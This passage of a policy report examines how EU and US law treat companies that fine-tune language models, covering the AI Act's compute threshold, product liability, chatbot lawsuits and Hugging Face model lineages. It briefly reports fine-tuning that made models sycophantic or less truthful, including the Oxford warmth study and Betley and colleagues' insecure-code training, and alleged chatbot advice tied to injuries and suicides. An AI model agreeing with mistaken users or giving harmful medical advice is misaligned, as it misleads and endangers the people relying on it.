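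## The EU threshold for modified models

The FDA's rules protect patients, but they don't cover the electricity supplier's chatbot or a general assistant. The EU's AI Act applies to language models in every industry, but it places almost no duties on fine-tuners as makers of models and doesn't require all of them to check for a loss of truthfulness. The European Commission treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model only after a very large amount of further training.

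### One third of the original training

Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Fine-tuning can create a new model under the Act, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will decide this. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They don't determine who pays for harm under other laws, such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

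The Commission considers a fine-tuner, or "downstream modifier", a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

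If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (1 followed by 25 zeros) if that model is classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if not.

For many language models, the guidelines estimate compute with a simple formula:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens, a reasonable estimate for two passes through the 1,617 conversations in the Oxford warmth study. The model's developer originally trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

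| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The company's fine-tuning | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Threshold if the original compute is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Threshold if it is known | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The company would need about 1.7 million times as much training to reach the threshold. At the speed the Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100, one chip could do the company's fine-tuning in about 43 minutes but would take about 135 years to reach the threshold. Even the lower threshold is 26,000 times the computing power the company used.

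The amount of compute used in training doesn't show how the training changed the model. The Oxford warmth training and Betley and colleagues' training on insecure code both made models worse with far less compute than the threshold. The broader test that the threshold stands in for might also miss such changes, because a model can start agreeing with mistaken users and keep all its capabilities.

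A company that fine-tunes a model through an upstream developer's interface may not count as a modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the Commission attributes the change to the upstream developer, the fine-tuned model is treated as a later stage of that developer's model.

### What a new provider would have to do

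A fine-tuner who did pass the threshold would take on these duties, but only for the modification and its training data:

| Duty | What the fine-tuner would supply |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How it trained and tested the modification, including evaluation results, for the authorities on request |
| Information for other companies | What they need to know to build the modified model into their products |
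| Copyright policy | How it complies with copyright law when it uses new training data |
| Public summary | A description of the new training data |
| EU representative | A representative in the EU, if the fine-tuner is based elsewhere |

If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The fine-tuner must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

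None of these duties requires a fine-tuner to compare its model's truthfulness with the base model's. The technical documentation comes closest, but a fine-tuner could report that its model answers 80% of medical questions correctly without mentioning that the base model answered 90%. Evaluations for systemic risk cover much larger dangers than a few more wrong answers to medical questions.

### Why the Commission chose compute

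The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply easily. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. It admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach as technology develops.

The threshold is relative so that it treats large and small models alike. Training on the same data takes ten times as much compute if the model is ten times as large. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modest changes to large models but miss bigger changes to small ones.

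The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly and to use enough data for the copyright duties to matter. It thinks the original provider of a model with systemic risk couldn't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. It accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold now and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". In its FAQ, the Commission presents the high threshold as an advantage because it lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without an excessive burden.

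These are good reasons not to demand a copyright policy from a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend. But they support only the claim that large modifications matter. The Commission offers no evidence that small modifications leave a model as truthful as before, and the fine-tuning experiments show that they often make it less truthful.

### High-risk products

A fine-tuner can also take on duties because of what its product is for. The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, the product that contains the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that different companies can be the provider of each. The strictest rules for systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices, as well as systems for certain purposes in recruitment, education and law enforcement.

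*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how Article 25 of the Act can make a company the provider of a high-risk system that someone else first put on the market. This happens if the company substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original safety assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose.

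Neither rule depends on compute. In one of CERRE's examples, a company writes a prompt that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it trains nothing. Article 25 therefore covers some prompts that the proposed duty leaves out.

Other cases are less clear. An employer might retrain its recruitment software on the past year's applications, slightly shifting accuracy between demographic groups, or a vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Whether such a change is substantial depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated, so it helps providers to describe future changes in advance, as device makers do in their change plans. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

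The diabetes company would be a provider even without Article 25, because it builds its app and sells it under its own name. The app would probably be high-risk as a medical device. The electricity supplier's chatbot probably wouldn't be high-risk, because the Act's energy category covers safety components used in managing the electricity supply, not advice about bills.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and to remain so throughout their use. Providers must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by what measure. The article sets a minimum standard without giving a number. It doesn't require a comparison with the base model, and the instructions wouldn't have to include the base model's score.

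Article 25 involves a kind of comparison, since a change is substantial only in relation to the version somebody originally assessed. CERRE points out that this comparison doesn't work for general chatbots, which "lack the anchoring reference point of an initial conformity assessment". The proposed duty avoids this by using the base model's answers as the reference point.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cobalt gives these dates:

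| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purposes, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by member states, which made compliance harder than expected. Until August 2028, the diabetes company has to follow EU medical device law but not the AI Act's accuracy rule.

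The amendment also gives new providers more help. The revised Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the company that first supplied a system to share relevant documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. A new provider could use that access to run the original system and its own version on the same questions. However, the supplier does not have to share any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious supplier has good reason to include that restriction in its terms.

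### California's attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from AI models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that fine-tuned versions didn't cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. This would have protected small fine-tuners, but it would also have given upstream developers a reason not to publish their weights, since they would have been responsible for other people's changes. The bill had no test of truthfulness, and it would not have covered the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, which took too little compute.

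Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection is even stronger for truthfulness, because a small medical chatbot can mislead a patient as easily as a large one.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also counts the compute used in fine-tuning towards a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The report covers topics such as the model's intended uses and catastrophic risks, but doesn't have to compare the model's honesty or accuracy with the earlier version's.

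### Other possible triggers

If only some fine-tuners should have to test their models for truthfulness, regulators need a better criterion than compute for deciding which ones.

Intended use is easy to check, and the AI Act already has a list of high-risk uses. But a companion app might not be on that list, whatever its users ask it. The boundaries are also hard to draw. CERRE describes an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some people in HR then use to summarise and compare CVs. If that made the employer a provider, the strictest rules would apply to many ordinary businesses.

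The number of users is a better guide to how much harm a loss could do. The same loss of accuracy produces a hundred times as many extra wrong answers in a chatbot that answers 50,000 questions a month as in one that answers 500. The Act already treats a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk. However, a company doesn't know before release how many users it will attract, so the requirement to test might apply only after it passes a certain number. Someone who publishes a model's weights may never know how many people use it.

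A regulator could also measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggested two ways to do this in a study for the Commission's research centre. One is to estimate each model's level in several broad abilities and add up the differences. The other is to compare the models' answers question by question, allowing for agreement by chance. In its simplest form, which looks only at whether each answer is right, the calculation is:

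> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the two models get exactly the same questions right, and 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models with the same accuracies would. In the electricity supplier's test of 2,000 questions, the two models were both right or both wrong 90% of the time. Unrelated models with their accuracies of 85% and 84% would agree 73.8% of the time by chance, so the similarity is 0.62.

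Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad abilities, because the result depends less on the choice of questions. For truthfulness, comparing answers question by question seems better, because a small net loss can hide many changed answers, as it did for the supplier. A profile of abilities could also miss sycophancy, which is a tendency rather than an ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave such tendencies to future work.

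Neither method distinguishes improvement from damage, so a large change should lead to a full test, not an automatic fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold, which they consider a policy decision. They also looked at compute as an easier substitute and concluded that researchers would first have to test how well it predicts changes in behaviour.

Measuring behaviour requires somebody to test both models before knowing whether the full test is needed. A short screening test would reduce the work. A model's accuracy can't fall by more than the share of its answers that are newly wrong. If a fine-tuned model gives no newly wrong answers to 185 questions, we can be 97.5% confident that this share is below 2%, so any loss of accuracy is within a two-point margin. A model that gets one answer in a thousand newly wrong would pass this screen about five times in six. The supplier's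 model, with 5.5% newly wrong, would almost certainly have to take the full test. Since a bad model would then have two chances to pass, the regulator would have to make both tests slightly stricter.

The table compares the triggers for three fine-tuners, assuming that the regulator sets the limit on use at 10,000 questions a month.

| Trigger | Diabetes chatbot | Electricity chatbot | Student's general chatbot with 20 users |
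|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | No | No | No |
| High-risk use | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Number of questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screening test | Depends on the result | Almost certainly | Depends on the result |

A combination would probably work best. The regulator could require a test for high-risk uses and for products above the limit, and let a fine-tuner stop testing if a screening test finds no problems. The student wouldn't have to do anything, while the diabetes company would have to test before its first patient used the app. The compute threshold could still determine who has to document training data.

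## Liability for a fine-tuned model's falsehoods

The AI Act doesn't make most fine-tuners test for a loss of truthfulness, but a fine-tuner whose chatbot injures someone may still have to pay damages. If the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful enough, a duty to test may be unnecessary. One alternative to regulating fine-tuners directly that Williams and colleagues list is for governments to clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, applies to them. This would keep regulation narrow, but Williams and colleagues warn that it may not be enough.

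Suppose a patient misses her evening dose of long-acting insulin and asks the diabetes chatbot what to do. It tells her to take twice as much the next evening. Her blood sugar falls dangerously low overnight and she ends up in hospital. The base model would have told her not to double the dose. She could consider suing the upstream developer, the diabetes company, the website that hosts the base model's weights, or the clinic that recommended the app.

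| Defendant | Under the new EU directive | Under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Liable if its model was defective, but the correct base answer is a good defence | Liable if careless, or if it helped build a defective product |
| Diabetes company | Main defendant, even if it was careful | Main defendant, for carelessness or a defective design |
| Host of the weights | Rarely liable, mainly if it acts as a distributor and can't identify a supplier | Unsettled |
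| Clinic | Usually liable only under other national law, if careless | Liable if careless |

The host's position in the US is unsettled because of Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that the law doesn't mention software in general, and a court would have to decide whether model weights count as a user's post.

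### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old law still applies to earlier products, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so retraining an older chatbot in 2027 could bring it under the new rules.

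The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given its purpose and its users. People can reasonably expect a diabetes app to give safe advice about insulin, and a warning to consult a doctor wouldn't excuse an otherwise unsafe product.

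Under the directive, software is a product, including an AI system that people use over the internet, but information is not. The company could therefore argue that its chatbot merely gave the patient bad information. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who was hurt after following advice in an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot seems different because the software produces the advice as it runs, and the directive mentions damage that software causes "through its execution". The court has yet to rule on this.

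The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If the electricity supplier's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can't have a refund, she has to rely on contract law or another national rule.

The diabetes company counts as a manufacturer because it develops the app and sells it under its own name. It is also responsible for the components it chooses, including the model, so the patient doesn't need to show that fine-tuning changed the model substantially. That question matters more when a fine-tuner only supplies a modified model to others, because the directive treats such a fine-tuner as a manufacturer if the modification is substantial and outside the original manufacturer's control. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is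 substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and adds or increases a danger.

Hacker and Holweg want courts to use the AI Act's concept of substantial modification here, so that every new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer. If courts also adopted the European Commission's compute threshold, almost no fine-tuner would count as a manufacturer this way. Hacker and Holweg would avoid that by including smaller modifications that seriously increase risk.

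A modifier escapes liability if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. A language model has no separate part for insulin doses, so the obvious substitute is to ask the base model the patient's question. If it gives the same wrong answer, fine-tuning probably wasn't the cause. Because the diabetes company made the whole app, it couldn't use this defence, but it could try to recover some of the damages from the upstream developer.

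### When the upstream developer stays responsible

The upstream developer has a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model, and the base model's correct answer is good evidence of that. But it loses the defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which under the directive includes a modification it consents to. Open-weight licences usually give everyone permission to modify the model. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it possible or failing to prohibit it, but an express licence goes further than that. If courts treated the licence as consent, the upstream developer could be liable for changes it never saw. The argument for control is stronger when a customer fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers.

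The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby is therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the student's model into its product is liable for the model's defects. A product can be free of charge and still commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange. It is less clear whether a large developer acts commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers to its other services.

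Companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract, but no contract can limit what they owe the patient. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick advises upstream developers to require reports on modifications, rights to audit the fine-tuner and repayment of any AI Act fines it causes. Similar terms could cover injuries. Orrick warns that such conditions may make a model lose its open-source status under the AI Act, so they suit commercial licences better.

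### Evidence from the company's own files

The patient can't see how the company trained its model. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile documents that don't exist yet. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

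A duty to test could therefore help patients in court. If testing became a mandatory safety rule, a court might presume that a chatbot was defective when the company had ignored the rule. Without such a rule, a company that never tested has no bad results to disclose.

The patient can't win just by showing that the base model is more accurate, because the directive says that the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. The company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. Published experiments on fine-tuning make that harder to argue, at least for common problems such as sycophancy.

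Many countries were late in adopting the directive. Baird (2026) reported in September that Lithuania and Croatia had passed their laws, twelve countries had drafts, and seven more, including France and Ireland, had not published one. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in another five, including Spain. Until a country adopts the directive, patients there generally can't use it directly against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the drafts differ on the undiscoverable-defect defence, non-material damage and the disclosure of evidence.

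### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the US, the patient could sue the diabetes company for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. Negligence is the only kind of tort claim that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a Yale law journal. The patient could argue that a careful company would have checked its chatbot's insulin advice after fine-tuning.

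If the court treats the chatbot as a product, the patient could also claim that its design was defective. Depending on the state, she would have to show that it was less safe than ordinary users expect, or that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The base model would help her show the second, because it already exists and gave the right answer. The company would reply that its customers want a warmer chatbot. She could then point to an earlier copy from the same training run, if that copy was warm enough and still got the dose right.

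American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, and they have been reluctant to treat false information as a product defect. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating a poisonous mushroom. The court held that product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book.

The most important chatbot ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia blamed a Character.AI chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The insulin patient would therefore have to argue that the company's training made the model defective, and that this defect caused the wrong dose.

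The judge also let Garcia sue Google as the supplier of a component. Her complaint alleged that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists her other allegations, including that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google provided cloud services. An upstream developer that only publishes weights does much less than Google allegedly did, but one that helps a customer with fine-tuning comes closer to that role. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and four related ones, Ramakrishnan reports, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

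Most of the other well-known cases are against OpenAI. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, accuses ChatGPT of encouraging him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and hadn't caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers this case together with many others. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the argument was about an overlapping state court case, so the ruling doesn't show whether ChatGPT was defective.

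Two 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI involve medical advice from ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers the first, from July. In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, alleged that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. OpenAI trained the model and ran the chatbot, so a verdict in either case wouldn't settle how to divide the blame between an upstream developer and an independent fine-tuner.

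Lawmakers have begun to address liability for modified AI systems. California no longer lets a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers, including anyone who substantially modifies a system, under product liability principles. Under a model state bill written by the Future of Life Institute (2026), abilities gained through fine-tuning count toward whether an AI model is covered. That test concerns dangerous new abilities, so a model that had only become less truthful wouldn't meet it.

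### Proving that fine-tuning caused the injury

The patient has to show that the company's carelessness caused her injury. As Ramakrishnan explains, if her complaint is that the company didn't test its model, she must show that testing would have prevented the harm. A test of 2,000 general questions might not have included one about missed insulin doses.

If the company logged the conversation and kept both models, an expert could put her question to each of them many times. Suppose the fine-tuned model recommends a double dose in 40 of 100 attempts and the base model does so in five. The share of these wrong answers that fine-tuning caused is then roughly:

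> (40 − 5) ÷ 40 = 87.5%

That is well above the 50% that civil courts usually require. Average error rates would be much less helpful. If fine-tuning raised the chatbot's overall error rate from 15% to 17%, the same calculation would give only 12%. Fine-tuning would have to more than double the overall error rate for the result to exceed 50%, so a published non-inferiority result will rarely decide an individual case.

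She could avoid part of this problem by arguing that the company should never have sold a product that gave such advice, whatever caused it. The comparison would then mainly affect how the company and the upstream developer divided the damages.

Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar flexibility to help people injured by AI. He also proposes letting juries infer carelessness without further proof when a chatbot clearly malfunctions.

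None of this helps much if nobody kept a record of the conversation. Ramakrishnan points out that harm is often harder to trace to a model with public weights than to one run on a company's servers. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore have a reason to release the weights publicly, even though that is riskier.

### Zhang's proposal for fine-tuners

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that current law mostly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, even though the fine-tuner controls how the model changes. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" and builds a liability framework from five elements. The second column shows how they apply to the diabetes company.

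| Element | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Responsibility depends on control | The company answers for the effects of its own training |
| A duty of care throughout fine-tuning | It checks the data, the new model and later updates |
| Separate liability for data | It answers for harmful training conversations |
| Objective foreseeability | It can't plead ignorance of risks that a reasonable fine-tuner would expect |
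| Risk disclosure and record-keeping | It warns users and keeps its training and test records |

The framework would help with what Zhang calls liability fragmentation, where responsibility is spread across several companies. In the insulin case, the original model's developer could blame the fine-tuning, the diabetes company could blame the original model, and the clinic could blame both. Zhang thinks the EU's rules on substantial modification already move in this direction, while China's rules on generative AI provide a foundation but no specific way to assign blame to fine-tuners.

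Zhang's foreseeability standard and the record-keeping requirement would need more work before they could replace the proposed duty. The standard is about abilities that fine-tuning expands, but the diabetes chatbot lost accuracy it already had. A company could also keep perfect records showing that it never compared the fine-tuned model with its base, so the records would be of little use to the patient unless the duty of care included that comparison.

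### Should a passed test protect the company?

If the diabetes company had passed a non-inferiority test before release, it might argue that passing should protect it from the patient's lawsuit. The US Supreme Court has twice considered a similar argument about medical devices.

Under federal law, a state's safety requirements for medical devices cannot differ from the federal ones. When Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed, its maker argued that this rule blocked her lawsuit because the FDA had cleared the device through 510(k), a review that compares a new device with an existing one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue, partly because the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a full premarket approval.

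*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. The FDA had given the catheter full approval after reviewing the safety of the device itself, and the court held that this approval blocked his claims. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

A non-inferiority test is much closer to the FDA's 510(k) review, because it also compares two products without showing that either is safe, and the company runs the test itself. Full protection from liability would leave a patient without compensation for an error that the base model wouldn't have made.

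Ignoring the result would be equally unfair. A company that tested its model and found no loss took more care than one that didn't test. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not a complete defence, and the same approach makes sense here. The result should carry more weight if the test included questions like the patient's. In the EU the result would matter less, because the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but it might help the company rebut a presumption that the chatbot was defective.

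A regulator could offer more protection in return for more evidence. If an independent laboratory confirmed that the chatbot was no worse than its base and met a minimum standard for insulin advice, the law could shield the company from punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The patient could still recover her medical costs.

### The incentive not to test

Liability has some advantages over a duty to test. It covers harm from a bad prompt as well as from fine-tuning, and a regulator doesn't have to choose the questions or the margin. Companies whose products never hurt anyone pay little. But it works only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. A simple calculation shows why they may not. Suppose that releasing the chatbot carries a 2% chance of an injury costing $1 million, and that a $2,700 test would prevent it. The test would save $20,000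 in harm on average. Now suppose that an injured patient would have a 25% chance of suing and winning, and that the company could pay at most $400,000:

> expected payment = chance of injury × chance that the patient wins × what the company can pay
>
> = 0.02 × 0.25 × $400,000 = $2,000

A company that cared only about money would skip the test, because many mistakes would go unnoticed and a small fine-tuner may have few assets and no insurance. When the responsible companies are insolvent, the EU directive allows countries to compensate victims through special funds, preferably without public money, but these funds don't make companies more careful.

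Testing can also make a lawsuit more expensive. Ramakrishnan explains that a bad result helps prove that a product can cause harm and that its maker knew, which can lead to punitive damages. The company can use its testing to show that it was careful, but it may decide it is safer not to test. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can demand evidence about risks from them. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development.

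He thinks making companies pay regardless of fault wouldn't solve this. Evidence that a company knew about a danger would still increase the damages, and evidence that its product caused the harm would cost it even more. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects "perverse", and calls for government bodies or independent experts to ensure that developers investigate risks. His article is mainly about the largest developers, but the argument applies at least as well to small fine-tuners, who have less money to lose and often face less public attention.

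A duty to test would stop a company from choosing not to look for problems, and liability would give it a reason to act on the ones it found. The law could also make honest testing less risky. US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A similar rule could cover a fine-tuner that finds a problem before release and fixes it, but it shouldn't cover one that knowingly releases the model with the problem.

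## Open-weight model families

Publishing weights counts as release, so the proposed duty would also apply to people who share fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the website where most people publish and download open-weight models. Many of these fine-tuners are known only by an account name, so they would be harder to find and sue than the companies in the examples so far.

### How many models there are

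Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million of them, using uploaders' records of which model they started from. They found 191,072 fine-tuning links. In about 41,000 of these, the starting model was itself a recorded fine-tune, and in about 11,000 of those, the model before it was too. Some families spanned nearly 40 generations. The true numbers are higher, since many uploaders don't record a parent.

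A few families account for most new derivatives of open-weight models. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes repackaged copies and models that almost nobody had downloaded. By its count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

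Downloads are even more uneven. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied five years of download records and found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of the total. Hugging Face (2026) and the Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, attribute about the same share to only 200 models. They appear to have misread the study, which took the top 200 models for each week and so counted 2,875 over the whole period. More than half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for 2.4% of the total. These figures include image and speech models. Text generators made up about a fifth of downloads in 2025.

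### Missing bases, licences and test results

Nobody can compare a fine-tuned model with its base without knowing which model that is. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. Uploaders had left blank more than half of the licence fields and more than half of the fields for how they made the model from its parent. The written description doesn't always help. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 derived models from a dataset that leaves out the structured records. A program that searched the remaining text found the right base for 54.3% of them.

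Licences are often wrong as well as missing. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed at 15% of links between a model and its parent. The change was often from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, which the parent's terms may not allow. Ajibode and colleagues judged that about a third of the licence sequences they traced contained incompatible licences. The most common conflict was a model licensed for commercial use when its parent's licence forbade it.

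Information about testing is harder to count. About two-thirds of the models in the 2025 survey had a model card, the page that describes a model and its limits. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggested a program had written them. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Almost all had a card and 85% stated a licence, but the safety sections often contained only general warnings and no description of what had been tested. More popular models weren't better documented. Chae and colleagues also cite research in which independent users got worse results than the developers had claimed.

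### Which ancestor to compare with

IBM's Granite 3.1 family, for example, had 147 members across five generations when Laufer and colleagues mapped it. IBM's original model had 18 direct descendants. Five were fine-tunes, and 13 were quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the five fine-tunes had descendants of their own.

Under the duty as worded, a fine-tuner in the last generation would compare the new model with its immediate parent, not with IBM's original, so small losses could add up over the generations. The duty would also cover the quantised copies, because their weights have changed. But running the same program with the same settings on the same model produces practically the same file, so one published test could serve for all such copies.

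Some models derive from two others. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3, used in the second warmth study, has weights that come from Qwen3, but much of its behaviour comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose answers DeepSeek used as training data. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models fall under both the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, and the licence of the model each one started from. Under the duty, DeepSeek's version would be compared with Qwen3, and the warm model that the researchers made from DeepSeek's version would be compared with that version.

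A merge is harder because the weights themselves have two sources. Someone takes two fine-tuned models and combines their weights, for example by averaging them, in the hope of getting the strengths of both. Suppose two people fine-tuned the same original without testing the results, and a third person merged their models. The scores are true ones, with no allowance for chance:

| Model | Factuality | Honesty |
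|---|---|---|
| Shared original | 84% | 80% |
| Parent A | 84% | 72% |
| Parent B | 78% | 79% |
| Merged model | 83% | 75% |

With a margin of two points, the merged model passes against parent A but fails on honesty against both parent B and the original. Laufer and colleagues counted only the first parent listed when they measured the depth of each family. That works for a survey, but if a test did the same, the uploader would list parent A first and the model would pass.

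A merged model is better compared with the original model its parents share, because the uploader can't choose that original. The parents will usually have a common ancestor, since averaging requires models with the same structure. If they don't, the rule could require the merged model to match the better parent on each measure. Many merges would fail such a strict test, but merging is optional. Merges accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, so the rule would affect few users.

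### Why device rules don't fit

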